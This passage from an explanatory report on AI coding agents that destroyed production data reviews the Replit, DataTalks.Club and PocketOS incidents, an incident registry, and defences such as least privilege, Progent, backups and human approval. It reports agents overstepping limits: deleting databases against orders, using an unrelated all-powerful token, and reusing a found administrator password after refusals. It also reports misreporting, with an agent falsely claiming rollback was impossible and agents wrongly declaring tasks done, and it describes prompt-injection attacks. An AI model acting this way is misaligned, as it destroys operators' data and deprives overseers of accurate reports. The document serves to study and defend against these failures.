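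When Lemkin questioned it, the agent acknowledged running commands without permission. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent also said it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage at 95 out of 100. SaaStr similarly attributes the damage to the agent running destructive commands after its queries came back empty. That may be right, but a model will write a plausible explanation whenever a user asks for one. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that an agent's own account is not enough evidence to establish what it did.

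The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database and that Replit's rollback function could not restore a database. This could have made a temporary loss permanent. In a post of 18 July that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, listed database changes among the things a rollback covers.

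Most likely, the agent did not know that recovery was possible. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks. However, it told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, when it should have said only that it did not know of a way. Replit gave the agent access to its product documentation within two weeks, according to the company's changelog of 1 August.

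Reports disagree about the recovery. Hackaday wrote that Replit had no rollback feature, which Lemkin's post contradicts. The Fast Company article credits Replit with recovering the data, while Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it "manually". Both could be true if he started the rollback and Replit's system then restored the data. Lemkin later told Fortune that the agent was wrong when it said it had deleted the database, and that he should have challenged it. He may have meant only that the loss was not permanent, since Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had confirmed that the agent deleted production data.

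In a post that NDTV reproduces, Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases. He also promised an investigation and a refund, though Hua and colleagues point out that the refund depended entirely on his goodwill. Under Replit's current rules, the agent works on the development database and reads production data through a read-only copy.

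### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a learning community with more than 100,000 members. In February 2026, he asked Claude Code to help move a different website, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. By the end of the evening, the agent had deleted DataTalks.Club's course database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

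The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file. The command "terraform destroy" removes everything on that list, so its effect depends on which state file Terraform is reading.

Terraform already managed the course platform. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, says he added the new site to the same setup to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month. Claude had advised him to keep the two apart. The agent working on the new site therefore had authority over the old one as well. The rest happened within about an hour on the evening of 26 February:

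1. At about 10 pm, Claude ran Terraform on Grigorev's new laptop. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed yet and began creating everything again.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
3. He told Claude to find the duplicates with Amazon's own command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder, including the state file, from his old computer so that Claude could compare the two sets of resources.
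4. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. Claude wrote that it could not finish the deletion as planned and would use "terraform destroy", which would be "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it run.

The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers, along with every backup snapshot that Grigorev could see. He found out, probably within minutes, when he opened the course website and it was down. When he asked Claude where the database was, Claude correctly answered that it had been deleted.

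Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which explains the duplicates but not how the production system came to be at risk. While the file was missing, Terraform treated that system as nonexistent, so "terraform destroy" could have removed only the duplicates. The old file correctly described production, so using it made the same command dangerous in a way that a person checking only the command could not have seen.

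Amazon's event log showed a backup made at 2 am, but Grigorev could not open the snapshot. Around midnight, he paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Support staff confirmed that the deletion request had covered the snapshots too, but they found one that he could not see in his console. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

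Grigorev blames himself for the incident, because he had delegated commands he should have reviewed and had never fully tested his backups. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argues that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command. His own case supports this, since the command was suitable for removing the duplicates and put the course platform at risk only because the agent could access both projects.

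### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment when it found that a credential did not match. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

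The agent searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The founder, Jer Crane, had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he did not know it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

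Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the loss, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could restore the data. He used a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

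Railway then recovered everything. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said publicly that this took 30 minutes. They were counting from when the two men made contact. Leib puts the recovery on Sunday, "the day after the initial incident", but Crane's account places the deletion on Friday, so the data was missing for about two days.

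Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that tokens can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that Crane's covered the account. He concedes that token creation did not make the choice clear and that the easiest route gave too much access. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works. Crane also needed a limit on what the token could do, since a domain token restricted to the production project might still have been able to delete that project's storage.

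Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. These statements can both be true, but customers could not have known during those two days that their data would be recovered from the off-site copies.

A person could have made the same mistake. When a user deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, but the agent's request skipped this delay. Eleven days earlier, another customer, who did not mention an agent, had used the same request and deleted the wrong production volume. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee confirmed that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway added the 48-hour delay to such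 requests only after the PocketOS case.

Much of the press coverage concerned what Crane calls the agent's confession. When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, the software that tracks versions of code. The rule did not literally cover the agent's request to a storage provider, and a list of forbidden actions will always have gaps like this. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

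### Wrong paths and other people's systems

An agent that works on a user's own computer can usually delete any file that the user can. In 2026, a sub-agent deleted a home directory, the folder that holds a person's files, because the path in its command expanded to the wrong place. The command line replaces shorthand in a path with the full location before running a command. If a variable in the path is empty, the remaining path can point to a much larger folder.

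In September 2026, an agent destroyed 48,000 files by deleting through Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but redirect to other locations. A program that follows a junction while deleting a folder's contents also deletes the files at the other end. In both cases, as at DataTalks.Club, reading the command would not have been enough to see what it would delete.

An agent with wide internet access can also cause trouble on systems its operator does not own. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

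The delay was about three months, whereas Grigorev and Crane found their losses within minutes. They were running the agents themselves and depended on the systems that disappeared. The Australian government had neither advantage, and it had no record of what the agent was doing. An operator's permission to use the internet is also not permission from the owner of every system the agent can reach.

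### The Agent Incident Registry

Individual cases cannot show how common such failures are. The largest catalogue of them is *The Agent Incident Registry* by Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026). They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records, and merged duplicate reports. This left 487 records of events made public between 2022 and early September 2026. They count harm as "realised" only if a real person or organisation suffered a consequence.

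| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 92 failures without an adversary include the Replit case. Of the 92, 44 involve physical machines whose control systems do not use generative AI, and in another 10 the AI system did not itself take the action. Only the remaining 38 involve generative agents that acted, and 34 of those caused actual harm. The figures 38 and 34 are sums from the paper's breakdown by level of autonomy.

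Accidental failures usually become public because they hurt someone, so we can't conclude from 87 out of 92 that they nearly always cause harm. If an agent tries to delete a database and its login does not allow it, there is little to report. Kumar and colleagues note that controls that work seldom appear in public sources.

The registry cannot give a failure rate either, because the number of public cases depends on three unknown quantities:

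public cases = agent runs × failure rate × share of failures made public

If there had been a billion agent runs and one failure in 100 became public, the 34 harmful cases would imply 3,400 failures, or 3.4 per million runs. If one in 10,000 became public, the total would be 340,000, or 340 per million. The registry is equally consistent with both rates. Silent failures add to the uncertainty because nobody reports them.

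Comparisons within the registry have the same weakness. Among generative agents that acted, 54% of the records for fully autonomous systems involved realised harm, compared with 8% for systems that ask a person for approval. This gap is not strong evidence for approval steps, because only 2 of the 25 records in the approval group came from real attacks or accidents. The rest were mostly weaknesses that researchers found before anyone was hurt. The share of harmful cases also depends on who publishes, rising from 24% to 40% if the ten most frequent sources are left out.

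The registry also contains little information about permissions. Kumar and colleagues could not determine the agent's level of tool access in any of the 487 cases, and in 390 the sources did not state whether a safeguard had worked. One curator assigned the original labels, and a second person checked them without labelling the cases independently. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

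The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 prompt injection tests that all include an attacker. An agent could pass every test and still delete a production database during a routine clean-up.

### What the cases share and where they differ

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, identify two features common to the three database cases. Instructions did not stop the agent, and a layer that the agent could not reach saved the data. The details differ considerably:

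| | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was deletion part of the task? | No, the user had forbidden changes | Yes, but only of duplicates | No |
| Why the agent could reach production | One database for development and live use | Two projects in one Terraform setup | Account-wide token in an unrelated file |
| When the owner noticed | When the agent reported an empty database | Probably within minutes | Within 10 minutes |
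| What restored the data | Replit's rollback | A snapshot only Amazon could see | Railway's backups |
| Time to restore it | Within a day of Lemkin's first post | 24 hours | About 2 days |

Instructions failed for different reasons. Lemkin's agent acted against a direct order, and Yue's email agent kept deleting messages after she told it to stop. A model that followed instructions more reliably might have prevented both. It would have helped Grigorev less, because Claude was trying to do what he had asked and was wrong about what the command would remove. Grigorev was watching and had correctly stopped the agent an hour earlier, but the final step looked reasonable to him, so his supervision did not prevent the deletion.

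Narrower access would have helped in all three cases. Grigorev needed the duplicates removed, so his agent needed permission to delete, but only for things belonging to the new site. Crane's token should have allowed domain changes but no access to storage, and Lemkin's agent needed only a test copy of the contacts.

In all three cases, the owner had reason to believe the data was gone when it was not. The agent told Lemkin that no earlier version existed, Grigorev saw no snapshots in his console, and Railway's own documentation indicated to Crane that the data was gone. None of them had planned on the copy that saved the data, so their recoveries are weak evidence of how another company would fare. Tests that deliberately vary permissions and recovery methods are better evidence.

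These failures were also unusually easy to notice, because an entire database disappeared and a website stopped working or a screen came up empty. The deletion of the sales team's old orders in June left no such sign. The company might not find out until a customer asks about an old order, and by then its backups may no longer go back far enough.

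## Limiting what agents may do and making their actions reversible

Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all recovered their data from copies they had not planned on. A company can prepare for such mistakes by limiting what its agents may do and making sure it can undo their actions.

### Five levels of permission

Surapani and colleagues divide least privilege for agents into five levels, which for the sales team could look like this:

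| Level | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent can see | The gatherer has a query tool but no general database shell |
| Invocation | Whether the agent may call a tool at this step | The mailer cannot send anything until the writer has finished |
| Argument | Which values a call may carry | The mailer can write only to addresses on the mailing list |
| Data | What a call returns | The query returns orders without the notes column |
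| Delegation | What a sub-agent inherits | A helper created by the gatherer can read orders but not write files |

Common agent frameworks mainly cover the first level. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several of them and found that developers can limit which tools an agent has, but nothing checks by default whether each call is authorised. Only nine of the 35 developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026) had put access controls on their agents' data and tools.

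The tools an agent is allowed to use can change with each step of a task. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives the example of an agent that calculates a total and then emails it. During the calculation, the agent should have access only to a calculator, so that no text it reads then can make it send an email. The paper also recommends finalizing the plan before the agent reads any outside data. Malicious text then cannot add a step, although it can still end up in the body of the planned email.

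A permission can also remain active after it is no longer needed. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping permissions minimal over their whole lifetime. If the company lets the gatherer correct a wrong order one month, that permission may still work the next month.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose harness limits its authority for the whole task. The limit is based on a prediction of what the task will need, made before the agent has seen any project files or tool output, so instructions hidden in a file come too late to raise it. When the agent delegates work to a new sub-agent, it requests a share of that authority.

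### A policy for the July report

Suppose a manager asks the sales team for the July report. A program that sits between the agents and their tools could apply these rules:

| Call | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Query orders | June and July only, without the notes column | Allow |
| Write a file | In the folder for the July report | Allow |
| Send email | The finished report, to an address on the mailing list | Allow |
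| Send email | The finished report, to any other address | Ask the manager |
| Anything else | | Deny |

1. The gatherer queries the orders for June and July, and the program allows it.
2. The query is slow, so the gatherer tries to delete old orders. No rule permits this. The program blocks the call and returns an error, and the gatherer has to wait for the query or report the problem.
3. The mailer finds a message from a new distributor asking for a copy. The program pauses the email and shows the manager the address and the report.

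These rules would have prevented the failures in May and June but not April's, because the incomplete query and the email with the wrong total both satisfied every condition.

The database login should have the same limits as the policy. Otherwise, an agent that reaches the database another way, such as through a script, can bypass the program that enforces the policy.

### Who writes the rules

Writing rules by hand for every request would take a lot of work. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model write them from the user's request, while ordinary code checks every tool call against them. In their main example, the user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

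1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes a policy that also allows reading emails and posting to Slack. This expands the agent's permissions, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The new policy allows messages only to that name. This narrows the permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
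4. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the program blocks the call.

The model can propose any policy, but a solver determines whether a change expands the agent's permissions. The solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, compares the old rules with the new ones.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and handwritten rules stopped these too. The agents in these tests used GPT-4o, an older model. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of the AgentDojo attacks without Progent, which reduced the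 success rate further, from 6.8% to 0.5%.

The protection depends on how good the policy is. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in a tool result could lead the model to loosen the rules. The solver flags such a change, but someone still has to refuse it. Progent also checks only tool calls, so it does not catch a false statement in a report the agent is allowed to send.

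OAuth is a standard that lets users give a program limited access to their accounts, but its permissions usually cover a type of action, such as sending email, whatever the message or recipient. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, which treats the user's specific request as the permission. A request to send the July report to the mailing list would authorise that email to those addresses, and no permission would remain afterwards. Servers check each operation and its arguments without asking the user for separate approval. A vague request, such as "tidy up the database", would contain few details for PAuth to check operations against.

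MiniScope chooses among the permissions that online services already offer. It takes into account that some permissions include others, as permission to edit a file may include permission to read it, and selects a set that covers the task by minimising an objective function. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's paper does not discuss whether there is a single best answer. Suppose one permission lets the gatherer read every column for one month, another lets it read only totals but for all years, and either is enough for the report. Neither permission includes the other, so somebody has to decide which is riskier.

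A system can also block actions it should allow. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, treat both insufficient and excessive tool permissions as problems, and Surapani and colleagues call for tests that measure wrongful denials. Shi and colleagues report task success, but this only partly substitutes for such tests, because it misses a wrongful denial if the agent finishes the task another way.

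### Hiding risky tools

Progent blocks a forbidden call when an agent attempts it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a method that hides the tool instead. The method gives each tool a risk level and a list of facts that a trusted step must establish before the agent can see the tool. For example, an agent asked to reply to an email sees the sending tool only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

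The method also looks for a safe route to the goal. It gives every possible sequence of tools a score and chooses the lowest:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A read-only tool has a risk of 0, a tool whose effects are easy to reverse has a risk of 1, and a tool that sends, deletes or pays has a risk of 4. The risk is multiplied by λ, which the operator sets. At the default λ of 2, a single high-risk tool adds 8 to the score, so the method selects a route without it even if that route is seven steps longer.

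Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 simulated office tasks with 100 tools. They first used a scripted agent that obeyed an injected instruction whenever it could see the necessary tool:

| Tools the agent could see | Successful injections | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 100% |
| Those needed for the next step, whatever their risk | 25% | 100% |
| Those selected with λ = 0.5 | 0% | 89% |
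| Those selected with λ = 2 | 0% | 100% |

With λ at 0.5, the method often chose a short route through a risky tool and then kept that tool hidden because nobody had authorised it. Half of the tasks that needed an authorised action failed for this reason. With λ at 2, the method made no such wrongful denials.

With each of seven real models, as with the script, adding the risk rule cut successful injections from 25% to zero. The identical 25% rates match the share of tasks in which the simpler filter showed the models the dangerous tool. The set-up probably left them little choice, so the rate is weak evidence of how models behave in practice.

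The method depends on who can establish facts such as whether an action is authorised. When Iyer and Babu let injected text forge an authorisation, the defence collapsed. Their benchmark is lenient about authorisation because it counts reading an email or file as approval to delete it. A company would need an approval that only the user can give. The method also cannot stop an agent from passing a wrong value to a tool once the agent can see that tool.

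### Permissions and backups in a database experiment

In November 2026, Kaya and colleagues, who develop an open-source database tool, reported a large test of what limits the damage from agents' mistakes. They preregistered the test, publishing their hypotheses and main measure before collecting the data. They added many analyses after seeing the first results, and these are weaker evidence.

Their test database, for a fictional shop, had a production area for live data and a staging area for trials. They marked every fiftieth production record as protected. The main measure was how often a mistake destroyed or changed protected records in a way that the database's own recovery features could not undo.

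The first half of the experiment used no AI. Scripts made 22 kinds of mistake on four databases: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. Kaya and colleagues compared the least-privilege setup from each vendor's documentation with a denylist, a program that blocks commands matching dangerous patterns. SQLite has no user accounts, so this comparison covers the other three. The table shows the share of damaging cases that each defence prevented:

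| Type of mistake | Cases | Least privilege | Stronger denylist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting whole tables or similar objects | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 25% | 50% |
| Changing many rows | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Changing the structure of a table | 9 | 100% | 67% |
| Deleting a table with a found administrator's password | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Cleaning up production instead of staging | 3 | 0% | 0% |
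| Wiping everything | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Disguising a command to evade the denylist | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Deleting a table inside a transaction | 2 | 100% | 100% |

The denylist's perfect score on changed rows probably overstates how well it works. The same people wrote its rules and the list of mistakes in the same week, so the score partly reflects their knowledge of which mistakes to expect. Least privilege protected table structure better, but only because the setup forbids all structural changes, including ones the user wants.

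Vendors' least-privilege setups allow ordinary row deletions because many applications need them. Such a setup would not have stopped the gatherer from deleting old orders in June.

Backups did much better. Without preparation, 68 of the 80 combinations of mistake and database permanently lost protected rows, but none did with the minimum backup that each vendor describes. Kaya and colleagues present this as a check that the documented procedures work, since they made each backup just before the mistake, with no legitimate changes in between. A real company could lose whatever its customers entered after the last backup. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the data also did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

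### What happened with real agents

In the second half, six language models did tasks on nine databases in 9,468 trials. The prompts resembled ordinary requests, such as clearing junk from staging or freeing disk space, and did not mention the hazards. The models were small. Five had between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the sixth had 35 billion but used only about 3 billion at a time. Kaya and colleagues used them to generate realistic mistakes, so the loss rates do not estimate how often a leading model of late 2026 would cause damage.

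The table shows the share of trials with permanent loss, first with the default login and then with least privilege. The last column is post hoc and counts only original records, excluding a backup copy of the orders stored in the same database.

| Database | Preregistered measure | Original records only (post hoc) |
|---|---|---|
| MySQL | 15.3% → 6.9% | 7.2% → 6.7% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% → 5.1% | 4.9% → 4.9% |
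| Valkey | 13.2% → 0.2% | 11.1% → 0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% → 0% | 3.2% → 0% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% → 3.7% | 3.2% → 3.0% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% → 0.2% | 1.2% → 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% → 3.7% | 3.9% → 3.5% |
| Cassandra | 0% → 0.2% | 0% → 0.2% |

SQLite, the ninth, lost protected rows in 15.5% of trials. The low figures for ClickHouse and Cassandra depend on a recovery test that Kaya and colleagues added after seeing the first results.

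On the preregistered measure, least privilege reduced losses on six of the eight databases. Much of the reduction came from protecting the backup copy. In 215 of the 392 damaging trials with default logins, the agent destroyed only the backup copy. One task was to remove everything except the tables on a list, which did not include the copy.

In the post-hoc column, least privilege protected original records mainly where it forbade the command that had destroyed them. On Valkey, most losses came from a command that empties a whole database, and the restricted login could not run it. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, agents could still delete rows. In some trials, the database refused to let the agent delete or empty a table, so the agent deleted rows from it instead. When asked to free disk space, agents did this in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

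These differences come from about a dozen independent tasks per database, repeated with different wording, models and random seeds. On the strictest statistical test, the reduction in lost original records was not significant for any database.

Agents also looked for other ways in. The preregistered test of whether they would use an administrator's password left in the data was uninformative because they never found the password in the task designed to test this. They guessed administrator accounts in 127 of that task's 288 trials, and the databases refused every attempt. In a post-hoc count of the main trials with restricted logins, the password appeared in 106 trials and agents used it in 24 of them, usually after a refusal. Restricting an agent's own login does not help if the agent can read a more powerful one.

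Kaya and colleagues also compared the agents' final reports with the actual changes. On the preregistered measure, in 23.3% of the damaging trials the agent gave no report, denied the change, or failed to name what had changed. A post-hoc count that excluded accurate reports wrongly flagged by the scoring program lowered the figure to 20.2%. That is a minimum, because nobody reread the reports that had passed. In most of these trials, the agent ran out of turns before reporting. Kaya and colleagues advise comparing the database before and after to find out what to restore.

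### Asking a person first

Some actions are too useful to forbid, even though an agent can't safely take them on its own. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that an agent pause for human approval before any critical or irreversible action, such as making a payment or writing to a production database.

Human approval can stop attacks that automatic rules miss. When a person reviewed Progent's first policy and every later expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. The reviewer did not have to approve each tool call, and only 6% of the policy updates were expansions that needed review. Shi and colleagues argue that requiring approval for every call would remove much of the benefit of an agent.

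Frequent requests may also lead people to accept them without reading, because most are harmless. For Progent's main results, Shi and colleagues assumed the extreme case of a user who approved every expansion of the policy. Even then, only 1.0% of attacks succeeded, largely because the initial policy was already narrow. A system that relied on approval alone would give such a user no protection.

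Even someone paying attention can approve a harmful command, as Grigorev did when he let "terraform destroy" run because the command did not show him that it would remove the course platform. In June, a useful approval request would have stated that the gatherer's command would permanently delete all orders more than two years old from the production database. The program should work out a command's effects itself, because an agent that misunderstands its command will describe it wrongly.

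Requiring approval also prevents only the errors that the person notices. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists errors in already approved operations as one of the limits of this defence. If the manager approves sending the April report without noticing that the total is wrong, the agent sends it with the error.

### Sandboxes and dry runs

A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. This limits the damage from a wrong path or an unexpected script, but it doesn't prevent mistaken actions within those limits. If the gatherer's sandbox allows a connection to the order database, the permissions of the login it uses determine what it can do there.

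Permissions and sandboxes also depend on each other. Kaya and colleagues ran their agents in a process with no shell and connected them to most of the databases over the network. If the agents had been able to run commands inside a database's own container, they could have used local connections that bypass the restricted login.

A dry run shows what a command would do without carrying it out. Terraform can list everything it is about to remove. At DataTalks.Club, such a list would have included the course database, though somebody would still have had to read it to notice.

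Some databases let an agent do a kind of dry run using a transaction, a group of commands that take effect together or not at all. The agent can delete a table inside the transaction, count what was deleted and then roll everything back. In the scripted tests, this worked on PostgreSQL and SQLite. On MySQL and MariaDB, the command to delete a table ends the transaction and takes effect at once, so the rollback did not restore the table.

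### Delayed deletion and backups

Some systems keep deleted data for a while by default. Cassandra copies a table before deleting or emptying it, and these copies undid the damage in 82 of the 83 main trials where agents had destroyed protected rows. In the other trial, the agent changed individual rows, which Cassandra does not copy first. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for 480 seconds. That was long enough in the experiment, where the recovery test ran within seconds, but it would not have helped Grigorev or Crane, who took minutes to notice the loss and longer to find a way to recover the data. Railway's 48-hour delay would have been long enough for both.

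A delay works only if the agent cannot skip it. ClickHouse has an option to delete a table immediately, and PocketOS's agent used a type of request that Railway's delay did not yet cover.

Backups need to be out of the agent's reach for the same reason. If a backup is in the same database under the same login, the agent may delete it while cleaning up. The sales team's backups should belong to an account that none of the four agents can use. The company should also practise restoring them, since Kaya and colleagues found that some settings people might expect to help did not. Valkey, for example, saves snapshots by default, but its command for emptying every database also overwrote the snapshot with an empty one.

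These measures cannot undo a sent email. Once the May report had reached the distributor, the distributor would still know about the customer even if the company restored all its files. The mailer could hold each message leaving the company for an hour, which would give someone time to cancel it.

### Official guidance

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has a list for AI agents. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Risk Taxonomy* reproduces its ten headings. The most relevant here are tool misuse (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), memory and context poisoning (ASI06), insecure communication between agents (ASI07) and cascading failures (ASI08). The exploitation of people's trust in agents (ASI09) is also relevant to approval. Words such as "abuse", "poisoning" and "exploitation" suggest an attacker, and no heading names the accidental disclosure of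 private data. A company that used the headings as a checklist could overlook failures like the one in May.

On 1 May 2026, the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, which is stricter than much current practice. By that standard, the sales team should not have had any access to the clerk's notes.

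For permissions, the agencies recommend that organisations:

- limit each agent to the minimum its task needs, and check authorisation at every request instead of once at start-up;
- replace permanent passwords with credentials that expire when the job ends;
- prevent agents from changing their own permissions, and put an expiry time on anything they delegate.

They want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval, such as system resets, connections out of the network and the deletion of critical records. They also advise classifying actions by how easy they are to reverse, and keeping a way to return the system to a known good state. Until security methods mature, they say, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

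The guidance contains no experiments, but the database study supports much of this advice. The agencies' suggestion that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes looks weaker. In the group experiments, adding agents helped far less than giving them the relevant evidence, so several agents that had all read the same incomplete table could easily approve the same mistake.

For logs in particular, the agencies recommend that agents have no write access and that a person review any deletion request before it goes ahead. This advice follows from one of their scenarios, in which a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security updates. An insider asks the agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying records that investigators might need.

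## Detecting silent failures and tracing them to their source

Permissions and backups limit the damage from a failure, but a company can restore its data only if somebody notices the loss in time.

### How common silent failures are

The estimate that about three quarters of failures in multi-agent systems are silent comes from *MAESTRO*, which runs 12 example systems for jobs such as stock research and travel planning. The failure count itself seems to cover only three of them, which all answer the same set of questions. They ran on six models, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers and sorted the failures by type:

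| Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete answer | 47.6% |
| Wrong fact or name | 27.7% |
| Empty answer | 16.0% |
| Program error | 6.4% |
| Timeout | 1.9% |
| Other | 0.5% |

The top two rows make up the 75%, so an empty answer seems to count as an explicit failure even though no software raises an error. If only program errors and timeouts counted as explicit, the silent share would be about 91%. But a user would notice some of the incomplete answers straight away.

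These figures are shares of failures, not of all runs. Wrong answers without an error signal were also common among all runs, because one of the three systems answered 70.6% of questions correctly on average and another only 48.3%.

### What passing tests leave out

Developers often accept a change to a program once it passes its tests. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, examined what this misses. They gave 150 security-related programming tasks to seven agent frameworks, four with several agents and three with one. All used GPT-4o mini. This produced 1,030 usable traces, and the code from each went through four checks:

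1. Does the code parse?
2. Does it pass the available functional tests?
3. Does a program that scans code for known security weaknesses find a serious one?
4. Does a scoring program find a risky combination, such as outside input reaching a command that executes it?

Code that passed the first two checks but failed either of the others was treated as a possible silent failure. Manual review confirmed 170 of the 252 possible failures, so about a third of the security warnings were false alarms. The 170 cases come to 16.5% of the traces, but this is not a general failure rate, because Bai and colleagues chose some tasks to find more examples of particular weaknesses.

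In one task, the code built a system command from external input, which would let an attacker run their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless input.

In 82 of the confirmed cases, agents left out a necessary protection. In 36, they added one that an attacker could get around, and in the other 52, they introduced a weakness that the original code did not have.

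Of the 115 multi-agent failures, 87 began in planning or design, before any agent wrote code. For example, one planner divided a task into reading a file and formatting the response, but did not say that users must be restricted to a safe folder. The engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the code after checking that it did everything the plan described. When a plan omits a requirement, every later check can easily miss it too.

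Bai and colleagues report that reviewers rarely flagged the weakness in the 170 confirmed cases. This does not measure how often reviewers miss such weaknesses, because a weakness that a reviewer caught and had repaired would not be among those cases.

Different frameworks also made the same mistakes. On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven frameworks left the same type of weakness. These shared weaknesses account for 107 of the 170 cases. All seven used the same model and nearly the same prompts, so a second framework would often have been a poor check on the first.

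### Checking the final state and asking the agent

A functional test can check the result of a run, but *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a stricter check. Its agents handle refunds, product recalls and stock records in a simulated online shop, and a program compares the final records with the expected ones, down to the cent. Across 720 generated tasks, the program accepted every correct solution and rejected every run that did nothing.

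Small models made 792 first attempts at these tasks, and the agent's own completion signal was wrong in both directions. In 124 attempts, the agent had apparently declared the task complete, but the final records were wrong. Another 31 attempts ran out of steps, although the work was done in 26 of them.

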